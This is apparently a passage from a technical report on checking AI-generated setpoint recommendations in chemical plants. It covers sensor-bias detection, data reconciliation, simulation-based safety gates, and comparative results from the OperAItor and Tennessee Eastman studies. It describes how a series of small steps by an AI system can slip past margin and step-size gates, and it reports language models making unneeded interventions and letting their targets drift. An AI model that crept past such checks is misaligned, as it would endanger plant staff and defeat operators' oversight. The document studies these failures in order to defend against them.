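When a controller compensates for a biased sensor, evidence of the bias appears in other instruments' readings. Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, studied a public set of simulated building data with errors of 2 or 4 °C in the supply-air thermometer. That thermometer's readings stayed in their usual range because the controller had compensated, but their correlation with the mixed-air temperature upstream went from −0.33 without a fault to +0.96 when the thermometer read 4 °C low. In summer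 this correlation fell to nearly zero, so a check on that one pair of instruments would have worked for only part of the year.

### The level reading at Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. It shows how long a false reading can go undetected when every possible check on it has failed, although no AI was involved. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours while the outlet valve was closed. The level transmitter measured only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the tower.

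| Time | Level on the operator's screen | True level, as the Board later calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid spilled over the top of the tower. It escaped through the relief valves and a vent stack, and the vapour ignited at about 1:20 p.m.

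The transmitter's calibration did not match the density of the hot liquid in the tower. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the calibration settings came from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975. A separate high-level alarm should have exposed the error, but its worn parts had jammed. Operators could not read the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, because residue had covered it for years. The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the false downward trend looked right, and the silent alarm seemed to confirm it.

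Subtracting the measured outflow from the inflow would have shown that something was wrong. Shortly after 10 a.m., the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the unit and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was too high, since little or nothing was leaving, but even these figures meant that about 660 barrels an hour were accumulating while the level appeared to fall. The two flows were on separate screens, and the control system did not calculate the balance.

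A gate that checked only for a current reading with the right tag would have accepted the tower level reading. A gate should also treat a reading near the end of an instrument's span as missing, and count a silent alarm as evidence only if someone has tested that alarm recently.

### Comparing two measurements of the same temperature

The most direct check is to measure the same quantity in two ways and see whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. If the measurement errors are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

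The reactor has no second thermometer, but the reaction heat its coolant carries away gives an independent estimate of the reactor temperature. The heat removed, Q, equals the coolant's flow rate times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature. The same heat passes through the reactor wall, so Q also equals UA × (T − Tc), where T is the reactor temperature, Tc is the average coolant temperature and UA measures how easily heat crosses the wall. Rearranging gives T = Tc + Q ÷ UA.

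Suppose the coolant removes 420 kW, its average temperature is 85 °C, and UA is 6 kW per degree. The estimate is 85 + 420 ÷ 6 = 155 °C, which is 5 °C above the thermometer's reading.

The random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C for the thermometer and 1.5 °C for the heat-balance estimate, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 2.25) = 1.58 °C. A three-sigma alarm sounds when the difference exceeds three standard deviations, or 4.74 °C. The table shows how often one test raises an alarm, assuming normally distributed errors.

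| Thermometer bias | Three-sigma limit (4.74 °C) | Two-sigma limit (3.16 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 0.3% | 5% |
| 2 °C | 4% | 23% |
| 3 °C | 14% | 46% |
| 4 °C | 32% | 70% |
| 5 °C | 56% | 88% |

The three-sigma alarm misses a 5 °C bias almost half the time and a 2 °C bias nearly always. The two-sigma limit catches more. But if the plant ran an independent test every hour, the three-sigma limit would produce a false alarm about once a fortnight and the two-sigma limit about once a day, which is often enough that operators would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

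A more precise second instrument avoids this compromise. If the technician inserts a reference thermometer that also has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the three-sigma limit falls to 2.1 °C. One test catches a 3 °C bias 89% of the time and almost never misses a 5 °C bias.

When two instruments disagree, operators can't tell from the readings alone which is wrong. With three, they can usually trust the two that agree, but not if those two share an error, perhaps because a technician calibrated both against the same faulty reference or the same deposit has coated both probes. The heat balance is less likely to share a fault with the thermometer, but it can also be wrong. If deposits on the wall reduced UA from 6 to 5.6 kW per degree, the reactor at 155 °C would need coolant at an average of 80 °C to remove the same heat. A calculation that still used 6 would give 80 + 70 = 150 °C, matching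 the faulty thermometer.

### Why repeating a test may not help

If the tests' errors were independent, repeating the test would solve the problem. Five tests would catch a 5 °C bias at least once 98% of the time. Averaging would work even better for small errors, because the standard deviation of an average of n independent differences is 1.58 ÷ √n °C. With ten tests it would be 0.5 °C, and a three-sigma alarm on the average would catch a 2 °C bias 84% of the time, compared with 4% for a single test.

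The heat balance's errors are unlikely to be independent, because every test uses the same value for UA. Suppose its 1.5 °C uncertainty combines 0.9 °C of random noise with a constant 1.2 °C error from UA (0.9² + 1.2² = 1.5²). Averaging removes the noise but leaves the 1.2 °C. However many tests the technician runs, the alarm's chance of catching a 5 °C bias cannot exceed about 88%, and its chance of catching a 2 °C bias stays near 9%. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) makes the same distinction for control charts: independent repeat readings restore the power to detect a change, but this does not apply to shared bias, drift or correlated errors.

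The technician should therefore spend an extra hour on a different kind of measurement rather than on more heat balances. If only the heat balance is available, recalculating UA after inspecting the wall is more useful than taking another hundred readings.

### Balances and data reconciliation

Mass and energy balances extend the comparison to instruments that measure different things. For mass, the residual is

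r = total flow in − total flow out − rate of accumulation

and it should be close to zero. An energy balance has the same form, with heat in place of mass.

A balance can only expose an error in a measurement it includes. Chahine and Noura tried an energy balance on the air-mixing box in their simulated building, but the faulty thermometer was downstream of the box and did not appear in the equation. The check's AUC, the probability that a faulty day gets a higher score than a normal one, was between 0.33 and 0.53, while guessing would give 0.5. A balance can also miss errors that cancel. If every flow meter in a plant reads 2% high, the mass balance still closes.

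Data reconciliation uses all the balances together. *Estimation of Feeding Composition of Industrial Process Based on Data Reconciliation* describes it as finding values that satisfy the material and heat balances while staying as close as possible to the measurements. In the simplest version, the software chooses values x to minimize

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² ÷ σᵢ²

where yᵢ is a measurement and σᵢ its standard deviation, so it adjusts the least accurate instruments most. The method assumes that the errors are random. To look for a bias, or gross error, the software divides each adjustment yᵢ − xᵢ by that adjustment's own standard deviation. A result beyond about ±3 is a reason to suspect the instrument.

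Suppose a column's feed meter reads 100 tonnes an hour and its two product meters read 58 and 36, each with a standard deviation of 1. Reconciliation shares the gap of 6 tonnes an hour equally among the meters, giving 98 = 60 + 38. Each adjustment of 2 has a standard deviation of 0.58, so all three meters score 2/0.58, or about 3.5. The test has found an error but cannot identify the meter responsible, because all three scores come from the same gap.

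In *Flow Fusion*, Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad (2024) applied this test to a Norwegian oil field with three flow estimates for each well, from a physical meter, a simulation and a machine-learning model. Between 28 April and 8 May 2021, the simulation sometimes estimated zero flow from a well that was open and producing. Reconciliation pulled the combined estimate towards this false value, which made the two good estimates look wrong as well. The test identified the right well but flagged all of its flow estimates. Additional rules picked out the simulation, and the software then repeated the calculation without it. Sjulstad and colleagues warn that the test produces many false positives. It also needs redundancy, because reconciliation never adjusts the reading of an instrument that no balance can check.

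### Comparing readings with normal behaviour

A Kalman filter predicts each reading from a model and then updates its estimate of the plant's state. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) gives the standard test, which uses the innovation, the difference between the reading y and the prediction. The innovation is e = y − Cx̂, where x̂ is the estimated state and C converts it into an expected reading. Its variance is CPCᵀ + R, where P is the uncertainty of the estimate and R is the measurement noise. For a single instrument, the test adds up e² ÷ variance over a recent window and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The filter's estimate can also replace readings from a failed sensor.

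With a window of ten readings, a threshold of 18.3 gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the innovations are off by one standard deviation on average, the expected total rises from 10 to 20 and an alarm becomes likely. But the filter keeps adjusting its estimate to fit the readings. If the biased thermometer is its main source of temperature data, the estimate follows the drift and the innovations shrink back towards zero. So the test is good at catching sudden faults but poor at catching slow drift or a bias present from the start.

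Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no physical model. It finds the main patterns in which a plant's measurements rise and fall together during normal running. Software then calculates two statistics for each new set of readings:

- T² = Σ tᵢ² ÷ λᵢ, where tᵢ is the strength of pattern i in the new readings and λᵢ is that strength's normal variance. A high T² means that the plant is following its usual patterns to an unusual extent.
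- Q = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², where xⱼ is a scaled reading and x̂ⱼ is the value that the patterns imply for it. A high Q means that the readings have stopped fitting the patterns.

Suppose two thermometers normally move together, and each reading is expressed in standard deviations from its average. If both read +3, as on an unusually hot day, T² is high and Q is zero. If one reads +1.5 and the other −1.5, neither reading is unusual alone, but Q is 4.5 and T² is zero. Sensor bias usually raises Q, while a change in operation that keeps the usual relationships raises T². PCA misses a bias that was already in its training records, because those records define what counts as normal. A drift common to all the thermometers can also look like a change in the weather.

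In Chahine and Noura's tests, a Q-type error score separated faulty days from normal ones perfectly in one air-handling system, but its AUC in a second was between 0.63 and 0.90. They attribute the weaker result to summing the error over all the instruments, which diluted faults that affected only a few. Their own method predicts each thermometer's reading from its neighbours. Its AUC was at least 0.999 for every sensor bias in both systems, and in the first it detected the mildest bias, 2 °C, on 83% of days with no false alarms. At 2 °C, however, it ranked a neighbour of the biased thermometer as the most suspicious. It was also trained on a simulated building with no faults, and few real plants can supply data from a period when every sensor was known to be accurate.

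### What no gate can decide from the data

In some cases no check will work, because the plant's data would look the same whether or not a setpoint was safe. Theorem 2 of Wan and colleagues puts this limit into numbers. It considers one action and two possible states of the plant, one in which the action is safe and one in which it is not. For any gate,

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

- ᾱ is the gate's risk in the unsafe state, meaning an upper limit on the probability that the set it certifies includes an unsafe action.
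- β is an upper limit on the probability that the gate fails to certify the action in the safe state. Wan and colleagues call 1 − β the gate's usefulness.
- δ measures how different the data look in the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any one event in the data, so it is 0 if the data are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap.

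The proof starts from the unsafe state, where the gate approves the action with probability at most ᾱ. The gate's decision depends only on the data, so moving to the safe state can raise that probability by at most δ. A useful gate must approve with probability at least 1 − β in the safe state, so 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ.

Raising the reactor's setpoint to 154 °C is safe if the thermometer is right and unsafe if it reads 5 °C low. If the thermometer is the only evidence, the data are the same in both states, so δ is 0. A gate that approves the change at most 1% of the time when it is unsafe must then hold or refuse it at least 99% of the time when it is safe.

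With the heat balance, the difference between the two temperature estimates averages 0 °C in the safe state and 5 °C in the unsafe one, with a standard deviation of 1.58 °C in both, so δ is about 0.89. If ᾱ is 1%, β must be at least 10%. The best achievable rule does somewhat worse than this bound. To keep the risk at 1%, the gate can approve a change only if the heat-balance estimate is less than 1.3 °C above the reading, which holds back about 20% of safe changes.

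The 1.3 °C limit is stricter than the three-sigma alarm's limit of 4.74 °C. If the thermometer read 5 °C low, a gate that approved the change whenever the alarm was silent would approve it 44% of the time. Engineers set alarm limits to avoid false alarms, so a gate needs its own, tighter limit for approving a change.

Wan and colleagues also show that actively testing the plant helps only if some test would give different results in the two states. Raising the setpoint by 1 °C moves the thermometer's reading by 1 °C whether or not the thermometer has a constant error, so repeating such steps would not reveal the error.

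The theorem still allows the plant to keep running. Calibration records might rule out a 5 °C error in advance. If they don't, the gate can choose a setpoint that is safe in both states, which for this reactor is any setpoint up to 152 °C. If no such setpoint existed, the plant would have to switch to its fallback.

### How much an undetected error matters

A wrong reading does not always lead to a bad result. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) examined this with a digital twin. A digital twin is normally a simulator kept in step with a particular plant by its live data, but this one represented four invented buildings, with five zones each, over 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller decided whether to boost the ventilation based on whether carbon dioxide had reached 1,000 parts per million. Saad Saoud compared a controller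 that used drifting sensors with one that was given the true values.

With normal drift, the two controllers disagreed on 2.59% of decisions, yet carbon dioxide was above the threshold about 41% of the time under both. With eight times the drift, disagreement rose to 7.00%, but the time above the threshold still differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Smoothing the readings with a median of the last three made the decisions worse, raising disagreement under normal drift from 2.59% to 6.31%, because the smoothed value lagged behind the true one.

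These results are reassuring for similar buildings but less so for the reactor. The simulated drift wandered up and down at random, so unnecessary boosts and missed ones partly cancelled out, and the air in a room changes slowly enough that a brief mistake has little effect. A thermometer that always reads 5 °C low keeps pushing the reactor in the same direction, with only 3 °C left before the limit. Saad Saoud did not test a persistent bias and names it as an important next experiment.

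Plant engineers can run that experiment on their own simulator by adding a constant error to one instrument at a time and recording how large the error must be before a true value crosses a limit. The simulator has to start from a state the engineers specify, because starting from biased readings would carry the bias into the simulation. The instruments with the smallest tolerable errors should be the first to get an independent second measurement.

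## Simulating a recommendation before applying it

The gate's fixed rules can check that 154 °C is below the reactor's limit, but not whether the temperature will overshoot on the way there or whether the change will overfill a tank downstream. A shadow rollout can test for both problems by simulating the plant with and without the change before anyone applies it.

### The procedure

1. Copy the current state of the plant, including temperatures, levels, compositions, controller settings and any known faults.
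2. Simulate the plant twice from this copy, once with the recommended change and once with the current setpoint. Keep the feed, the weather and any simulated noise the same in both runs.
3. Compare the runs for trips and for the smallest margin to each limit.
4. Pass the change, hold it for a person or refuse it. A simulation that fails to finish is a reason not to apply the change.
5. Check the live plant again just before writing the new setpoint.

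The run without the change is necessary because the plant may already be heading for a trip. A change that leads to a trip in five hours does harm if the plant would otherwise have kept running, but it delays the trip by four hours if the plant would otherwise have tripped in one.

In a real plant, copying the state is the hardest step because there are far more quantities than instruments to measure them. Even the simulated plant that Alhazmi used has 50 state variables and only 41 measurements, all noisy. Software called an observer, such as a Kalman filter, has to estimate the missing values from the readings. *Dynamic output-feedback stabilization of uncertain linear dynamics via digital twins* (2026) treats the observer as the part that keeps a twin synchronized with its plant. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) states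 that its results hold only if the simulator's state faithfully represents the physical process.

The simulated change must also be the one that the gate will write. In Ko and Lin's *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), a language model turned operators' requests into simulated scenarios for four surgical-instrument sorting lines. Checks caught seven of eight invalid requests, but a mistranslated priority rule still reached the simulator. Because a simulation can accurately model the wrong change, it should take its tag and value directly from the command waiting at the gate.

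### Rules for comparing the two runs

Alhazmi's screen simulates six hours and vetoes a change if any of these conditions holds:

- The plant trips with the change but not without it.
- The plant trips more than six minutes sooner with the change.
- The reactor pressure comes within 25 kPa of its limit, and the margin is at least 1 kPa smaller than without the change.
- The reactor temperature comes within 3 °C of its limit, and the margin is at least 1 °C smaller than without the change.

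Tank levels have no minimum margin, because tanks are there to absorb swings. Only the two trip conditions cover them.

T4, the simulation step of the ADMIT framework, uses a relative margin instead. In the version by Vyas and Mercangöz, the margin to an upper limit is

m = (L − s) ÷ (L − s₀)

where L is the limit, s is the simulated value and s₀ is the normal value. The margin is 1 at normal operation and 0 at the limit. T4 takes the smallest margin of any monitored quantity over 30 minutes. It rejects a change that crosses a protective limit, or that leaves this smallest margin more than 0.2 below its value without the change.

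The two sets of rules disagree about the hypothetical reactor. Suppose the limit is 158 °C, and the simulator predicts a peak of 154.9 °C with the change and 150.9 °C without it.

| Rule | Margin without the change | Margin with the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhazmi's temperature rule | 7.1 °C | 3.1 °C | Pass, because the margin is above 3 °C |
| T4 | 0.89 | 0.39 | Reject, because the loss of 0.50 exceeds 0.2 |

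On these numbers, T4 would reject any increase of more than 1.6 °C. That rule is sensible for a change meant to help a plant recover from a fault, which should generally not move the plant towards a limit. A change meant to earn more money deliberately uses up margin, so a fixed minimum margin makes more sense there, provided it is large enough to cover simulator and instrument errors.

### How far ahead to simulate

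A rollout cannot show a trip that happens after the rollout ends. Misra and colleagues therefore use the plant profile to set T4's minimum horizon, so that the AI system cannot shorten it and leave out a delayed harm. They say the minimum should depend on how fast the process moves and how long people need to detect a problem, intervene and recover.

By that standard, 30 minutes looks short even for the plant on which Vyas and Mercangöz used it. If the faults persist and nobody intervenes, 18 of their 20 scenarios end in a plant stop. In nine of those, the stop comes more than 30 minutes after the first fault, and in one it takes over three hours. In several of these scenarios, a rollout started soon after the fault would end with the plant still running. T4 could still detect a shrinking margin, but only if the margin had shrunk enough by then.

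The recommendation covers eight hours of feed, and downstream levels could drift for all of that time even if the reactor's temperature settles within half an hour, so eight hours is a natural length for the simulation. The first few minutes also deserve their own check. Rosenthal simulates 30 minutes and separately flags any violation in the first five, because the next decision would come too late to prevent it.

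A longer horizon requires more assumptions about the future. Rosenthal keeps the feed as it was at the moment of copying, while Vyas and Mercangöz leave current faults in place and ignore later events. Either assumption is reasonable for half an hour. But over eight hours, the cooling water may warm up in the afternoon, so the reactor's engineers should add a pair of runs with the warmest water they expect.

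### Errors in the simulator's model

Comparing two runs cancels some errors. If the simulated temperature is 2 °C too high in both, the difference between them is still right, although each run's margin to the upper temperature limit is 2 °C too small. Errors in the simulated plant response, such as those caused by modeling fouled cooling surfaces as clean, do not cancel.

Engineers can find this kind of error by comparing earlier predictions with what happened after each change. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates the comparison for a simulated mobile network, where a digital twin helps choose a transmitter's power. The software keeps a moving average of the gap between predicted and observed performance. It follows the twin while the gap is small and switches to the best setting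 already seen on the live network when the gap passes a threshold. When the twin had a severe error of 10 decibels, this method cut the shortfall against the best possible result from 11.19 to 0.55 on the study's scale.

The method assumes that the best setting stays roughly the same, which is not true of a reactor whose feed changes every eight hours. The monitoring part is easier to reuse. If the average gap between simulated and actual readings grows too large, the gate can stop accepting the simulator's passes until an engineer finds the cause.

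The usual repair is to adjust the simulator until it matches the plant again. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) demonstrates this on a machine whose top speed had fallen. Software re-estimated the speed from each of 50 runs that no longer matched the twin. The estimates were good but depended heavily on the initial guess, and an engineer could have read the new top speed directly from the measurements. Inspecting the mismatch first is good practice because the plant's response may not be what changed, and different causes need different repairs. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) reports that the pattern of prediction errors can be used to distinguish normal running, sensor noise, drift and a change in the plant's behaviour with useful accuracy.

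### Stale snapshots

The plant's state keeps changing while the simulator runs, so a recommendation may be outdated by the time the simulation finishes. *Darpan* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) addresses this problem in distributed computing, where software decides which machine should do which job. The software evaluates all candidate decisions from the same snapshot so that the comparison is fair. It then checks the chosen decision against the latest live state, since a machine may have gone offline in the meantime. In the paper's trials, going from capturing the state to rejecting an outdated decision took about 2 milliseconds on average. The check covers only whether the decision is still possible, and in a plant it would also need to cover whether the decision is still safe.

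For the reactor, the run without the change can be used to check whether the simulation is out of date. Suppose the software copies the state at 10:00 and an operator approves the change at 10:40. The unchanged run predicts the readings at 10:40. If the live readings match that prediction, the feed is the same, and nobody has touched the controls, the comparison probably still applies. If the readings differ from the prediction by more than the usual noise, the gate should take a new snapshot and simulate again.

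Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during every decision, so their results could have been different if it had kept running. With the language model Mistral 7B and a digital twin, a decision took 405 seconds on average, or nearly seven minutes. In one scenario, the pump that returns liquid to the top of the distillation column fails, and the plant stops 6.9 minutes later if nobody acts. Detecting that fault took about two minutes in a separate test. Detection and an average decision would together take almost nine minutes, so a real plant would have stopped before the decision was made.

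### OperAItor: 20 faults and five ways of checking

Vyas and Mercangöz's OperAItor study is one of the few that directly compare simulation with other checks. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and has eight control loops, five pairs of duty and standby pumps and 11 protective interlocks. Of the study's 20 scenarios, ten have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads low, and ten combine two or three faults.

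Without an AI system, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, and the plant earned $399,000 less than it would have without faults. About 90% of that loss is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the dollar figures mostly depend on the number of stops.

The study compared five set-ups:

- With no validation, the plant receives the first proposal that its interface can execute.
- With a language-model judge, the same model reviews the proposal in a second call.
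- With a digital twin, software simulates each proposal for 30 minutes. It looks for one that restores normal operation, and otherwise applies the best one that improves on doing nothing.
- T0–T3 are ADMIT's deterministic checks on evidence and procedure.
- T0–T4 add the 30-minute simulation and its margin rule.

Each cell in the table gives the plant stops in 20 scenarios, followed by the money recovered compared with having no AI system.

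| Language model | No validation | Judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9; $179,000 | 11; $135,000 | 5; $260,000 | 5; $259,000 | 6; $237,000 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven decisions | 7; $233,000 | 6; $245,000 | 7; $232,000 | 5; $265,000 | 7; $237,000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7; $235,000 | 7; $235,000 | 7; $234,000 | 8; $209,000 | 7; $238,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 7; $235,000 | 7; $235,000 | 7; $234,000 | 7; $235,000 | 7; $238,000 |
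| Llama 3.2 3B | 13; $109,000 | 15; $70,000 | 12; $131,000 | 7; $235,000 | 9; $197,000 |

GPT-5 nano appears twice because it ran under two schedules. Under repeated decisions, it could act every five minutes while the fault remained. Under event-driven decisions, which the other three models also used, it acted once per fault unless a serious new alarm or another pump failure followed. The fault diagnosis method also changed, so the difference between its two rows has more than one possible cause.

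Whether validation beat no validation depends on the model:

- GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions did better with every check except the judge, which added two stops.
- GPT-5 nano with event-driven decisions had two fewer stops with T0–T3 and one fewer with the judge. Neither set-up with a simulator reduced them.
- Qwen3 8B gained nothing in stops from any check. T0–T3 added one stop and cost $26,000.
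- Mistral 7B had seven stops in every set-up, and its savings varied by only $4,000.
- Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, went from 13 stops to seven with T0–T3, nine with T0–T4 and 12 with the digital twin. The judge raised them to 15.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The drop from 13 to seven is less likely to be chance, but the checks may not have caused it by blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama without validation took no action, so there was nothing to block. With T0–T3, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured action record and the feedback after each rejection helped the small model produce a usable command. If so, a plant might get part of the benefit just by requiring the AI system to fill in the structured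 record.

The small benefit from simulation is more surprising, because the digital twin was an exact copy of the plant. One reason it helped so little is that some scenarios offered few good actions. Most set-ups stopped in the same seven scenarios, which involve either a leaking drum or a loss of condenser cooling. In the four with cooling loss, a separate search over single permitted actions found none that kept the plant within its limits, so the simulator could reject bad actions but had no good single action to approve.

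Simulation helped most when a plausible action caused trouble elsewhere in the plant. In the leaking-drum scenario, GPT-5 nano without validation lowered the drum's level setpoint. The controller then drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes instead of 46. The digital-twin set-up cut the feed and raised a column temperature, which kept liquid in the drum until the leak ended. In another scenario, a vent lost most of its capacity. Without validation, repeated changes to feed and pressure kept the plant running until the fault ended, but they upset the balance between the units, and the drum ran low at about 237 minutes. The digital-twin set-up used an action that kept the plant running throughout.

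Simulation took 117 of the 147 minutes that GPT-5 nano's event-driven digital-twin set-up spent on decisions. Decisions in this set-up took 118 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for T0–T3 and 8 seconds without validation.

### Alhazmi's tests on the Tennessee Eastman process

Alhazmi tested language models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since the 1990s to compare control methods. Each configuration ran 39 episodes of 48 hours, covering 13 scenarios with three versions of the measurement noise for each. In 15 episodes, the basic control loops could cope on their own. In another 15, they let the reactor reach its pressure limit and trip if nothing else intervened. The remaining nine required a switch to a different product grade, which the basic loops could not fully do.

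| Configuration | Trips in 39 episodes | Interventions in the 15 episodes that needed none | Average output (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Script with nine alarm rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort (main model) | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

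All four language-model configurations did far better than the basic loops, but none did better than full conventional control, which had no trips and no unnecessary interventions. The language models produced 6% to 12% less than conventional control, partly because they ran the plant more cautiously. In the 15 episodes where the basic loops tripped, the main model fed the plant about 19% less than conventional control did and kept the pressure slightly further from its limit. Despite this caution, the four configurations intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes that needed no intervention.

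The language models were better than the script at finding causes. The main model's final diagnosis was right in 26 of 39 episodes, compared with three for the script, although both avoided every trip. A plant can also avoid trips while running poorly. In a larger test without language models, the script kept the plant running in 191 of 192 episodes, and conventional control did so in 189. But the script broke operating constraints for an average of 39 time steps per episode, compared with three for conventional control.

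Alhazmi then removed the shadow rollout for the main model, and in a further test removed the fixed rules as well. The model still completed 39 of 39 episodes each time. These results are weak evidence of how well the screen works, because in the original runs the rollout vetoed none of the main model's 468 decisions and the fixed rules rejected only three, for slightly oversized steps. The model could also try out changes on the same simulator before proposing them, so it may have dropped the bad ones itself. A proper test would remove the screen from a model that makes more bad proposals, such as GLM-5.2, which had 27 rejections.

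Alhazmi tested a stricter gate, which blocks changes the plant does not need, in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios. The pilot also tried a simulator that did not include the current disturbance. The table gives autonomous coverage, the share of time without a handover to an operator.

| Simulator | Without the stricter gate | With the stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the current disturbance | 100% | 40.8% |
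| Does not contain it | 84.5% | 39.5% |

The stricter gate took far more of the operators' time than the worse simulator did. Four scenarios are too few to show whether the extra handovers were worthwhile, but a plant that adopts such a gate will probably need people available more than half the time. The bottom row is also the closest that Alhazmi or Vyas and Mercangöz come to testing an imperfect simulator.

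### Safe steps that add up to an unsafe sequence

Alhazmi's three trips all followed changes that had each passed the screen individually. In each trip, the problem was the liquid level in the stripper, a vessel near the end of the process that purifies the product.

- Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a feed problem for a sticking valve. It changed four level setpoints before it made the change that would have helped, and the stripper overfilled at 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model diagnosed the feed problem and kept the plant running.
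- GLM-5.2 made five changes between 4.0 and 9.6 hours in an episode that needed none. The stripper ran low and tripped the plant at 16.5 hours.
- GLM-5.2 diagnosed another feed problem correctly and made the right change at about six hours. Half an hour later it switched to a wrong diagnosis, and the changes that followed overfilled the stripper at 22 hours.

Alhazmi's account of the first of these runs is inconsistent. Alhazmi reports in one passage that the screen rejected nothing in any of the three runs, and in another that the rollout issued its only two vetoes in the study during this run. Either way, the changes that reached the plant had passed the screen. If the vetoes happened, the screen stopped two bad proposals, but the plant still tripped.

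The six-hour horizon is part of the explanation. In the second run, the rollout for the last change ended at about 15.6 hours, nearly an hour before the trip. But a longer horizon alone would not have fixed the problem, because the rules compare each change with making no change. Once earlier changes have put the plant on course for a trip, the simulations with and without the new change both trip at about the same time, so the new change passes. The gate therefore also needs a rule that alerts the operator whenever the simulation without the change ends in a trip, regardless of the result with the change.

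A series of small steps can get past T4's margin rule, just as it can get past a limit on step size alone. Suppose the AI system raises the reactor's setpoint by 1.5 °C at a time. Each step uses 1.5 ÷ 8, or 0.19, of the margin, just within T4's allowance of 0.2. T4 passes each of the first four steps, although together they raise the setpoint to 156 °C and use 0.75 of the margin. The fifth step fails because its simulated peak of 158.4 °C crosses the limit.

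Rosenthal saw this happen on the simulated distillation column. When the feed increased and the product purity drifted, the language model sometimes treated the drifting value as its new target. The early proposals satisfied all nine constraints by a comfortable margin, and the gate blocked only the later ones. The gate then returned to the last target it had accepted, which had also drifted. In the worse affected of two operating conditions, the gate still cut the near-worst control error from 11.5 to 0.77 on the study's scale, but no run that Rosenthal checked returned fully to its specification within the hour. Adding a sentence to the prompt to clarify the target was more effective. The drift occurred in six of ten runs without that sentence and in none of ten with it.

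The gate could stop the reactor's setpoint from creeping by comparing every proposal with the setpoint that a person last approved. The second 1.5 °C step would then count as a loss of 0.38 and fail. For planned sequences, Alhazmi recommends simulating all the steps together and rejecting quick reversals. Alhazmi also wants software to compare measured levels and pressures with those predicted for earlier changes, and to hand control to an operator or switch to a safe operating state when they diverge.

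### Starting the simulator from a false reading

Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 150 °C when the true temperature is 155 °C, and the simulator's model is otherwise perfect. Whether the recommended setpoint of 154 °C passes the simulation then depends entirely on what goes into the snapshot.

| Starting temperature | Simulated thermometer | Peak without the change | Peak with the change | Verdict |
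|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C, from the reading | Accurate | 150.9 °C | 154.9 °C | Pass |
| 155 °C, the true value | Accurate | About 155 °C, then falling to 150 °C | About 155 °C, then falling to 154 °C | Pass |
| 155 °C, the true value | Reads 5 °C low | 155.9 °C | 159.9 °C | Fail |

An ordinary simulator produces the top row, and it passes a change that would take the real reactor over its 158 °C limit. In the middle row, the simulation starts from the true temperature but still passes the change, because the simulated controller reads that temperature correctly and cools the reactor to its setpoint, which the real controller would not do. The simulation rejects the change only when it includes both the true temperature and the thermometer's error.

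Neither OperAItor nor Alhazmi's study tests a simulator that starts from biased measurements. Five of OperAItor's scenarios include a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar low. At a normal setpoint of 3.0 bar, this error makes the controller push the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, past the 4.0 bar at which the first interlock acts. But OperAItor's digital twin copied the plant's true state and every active fault, so it had the advantages in the bottom row of the table. Alhazmi's simulator also had the exact state, so the results of both studies are a best case.

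Adjusting the simulator to match the plant can even hide the error. In the previous section's heat balance, the coolant removed 420 kW at an average temperature of 85 °C, and 6 kW crossed the reactor wall for each degree of temperature difference. A simulator started at 150 °C would have only 6 × 65 = 390 kW crossing the wall, and the missing 30 kW is a sign that something is wrong. Automatic recalibration could remove that sign by raising the 6 kW per degree to about 6.5, which would make the simulator match every reading.

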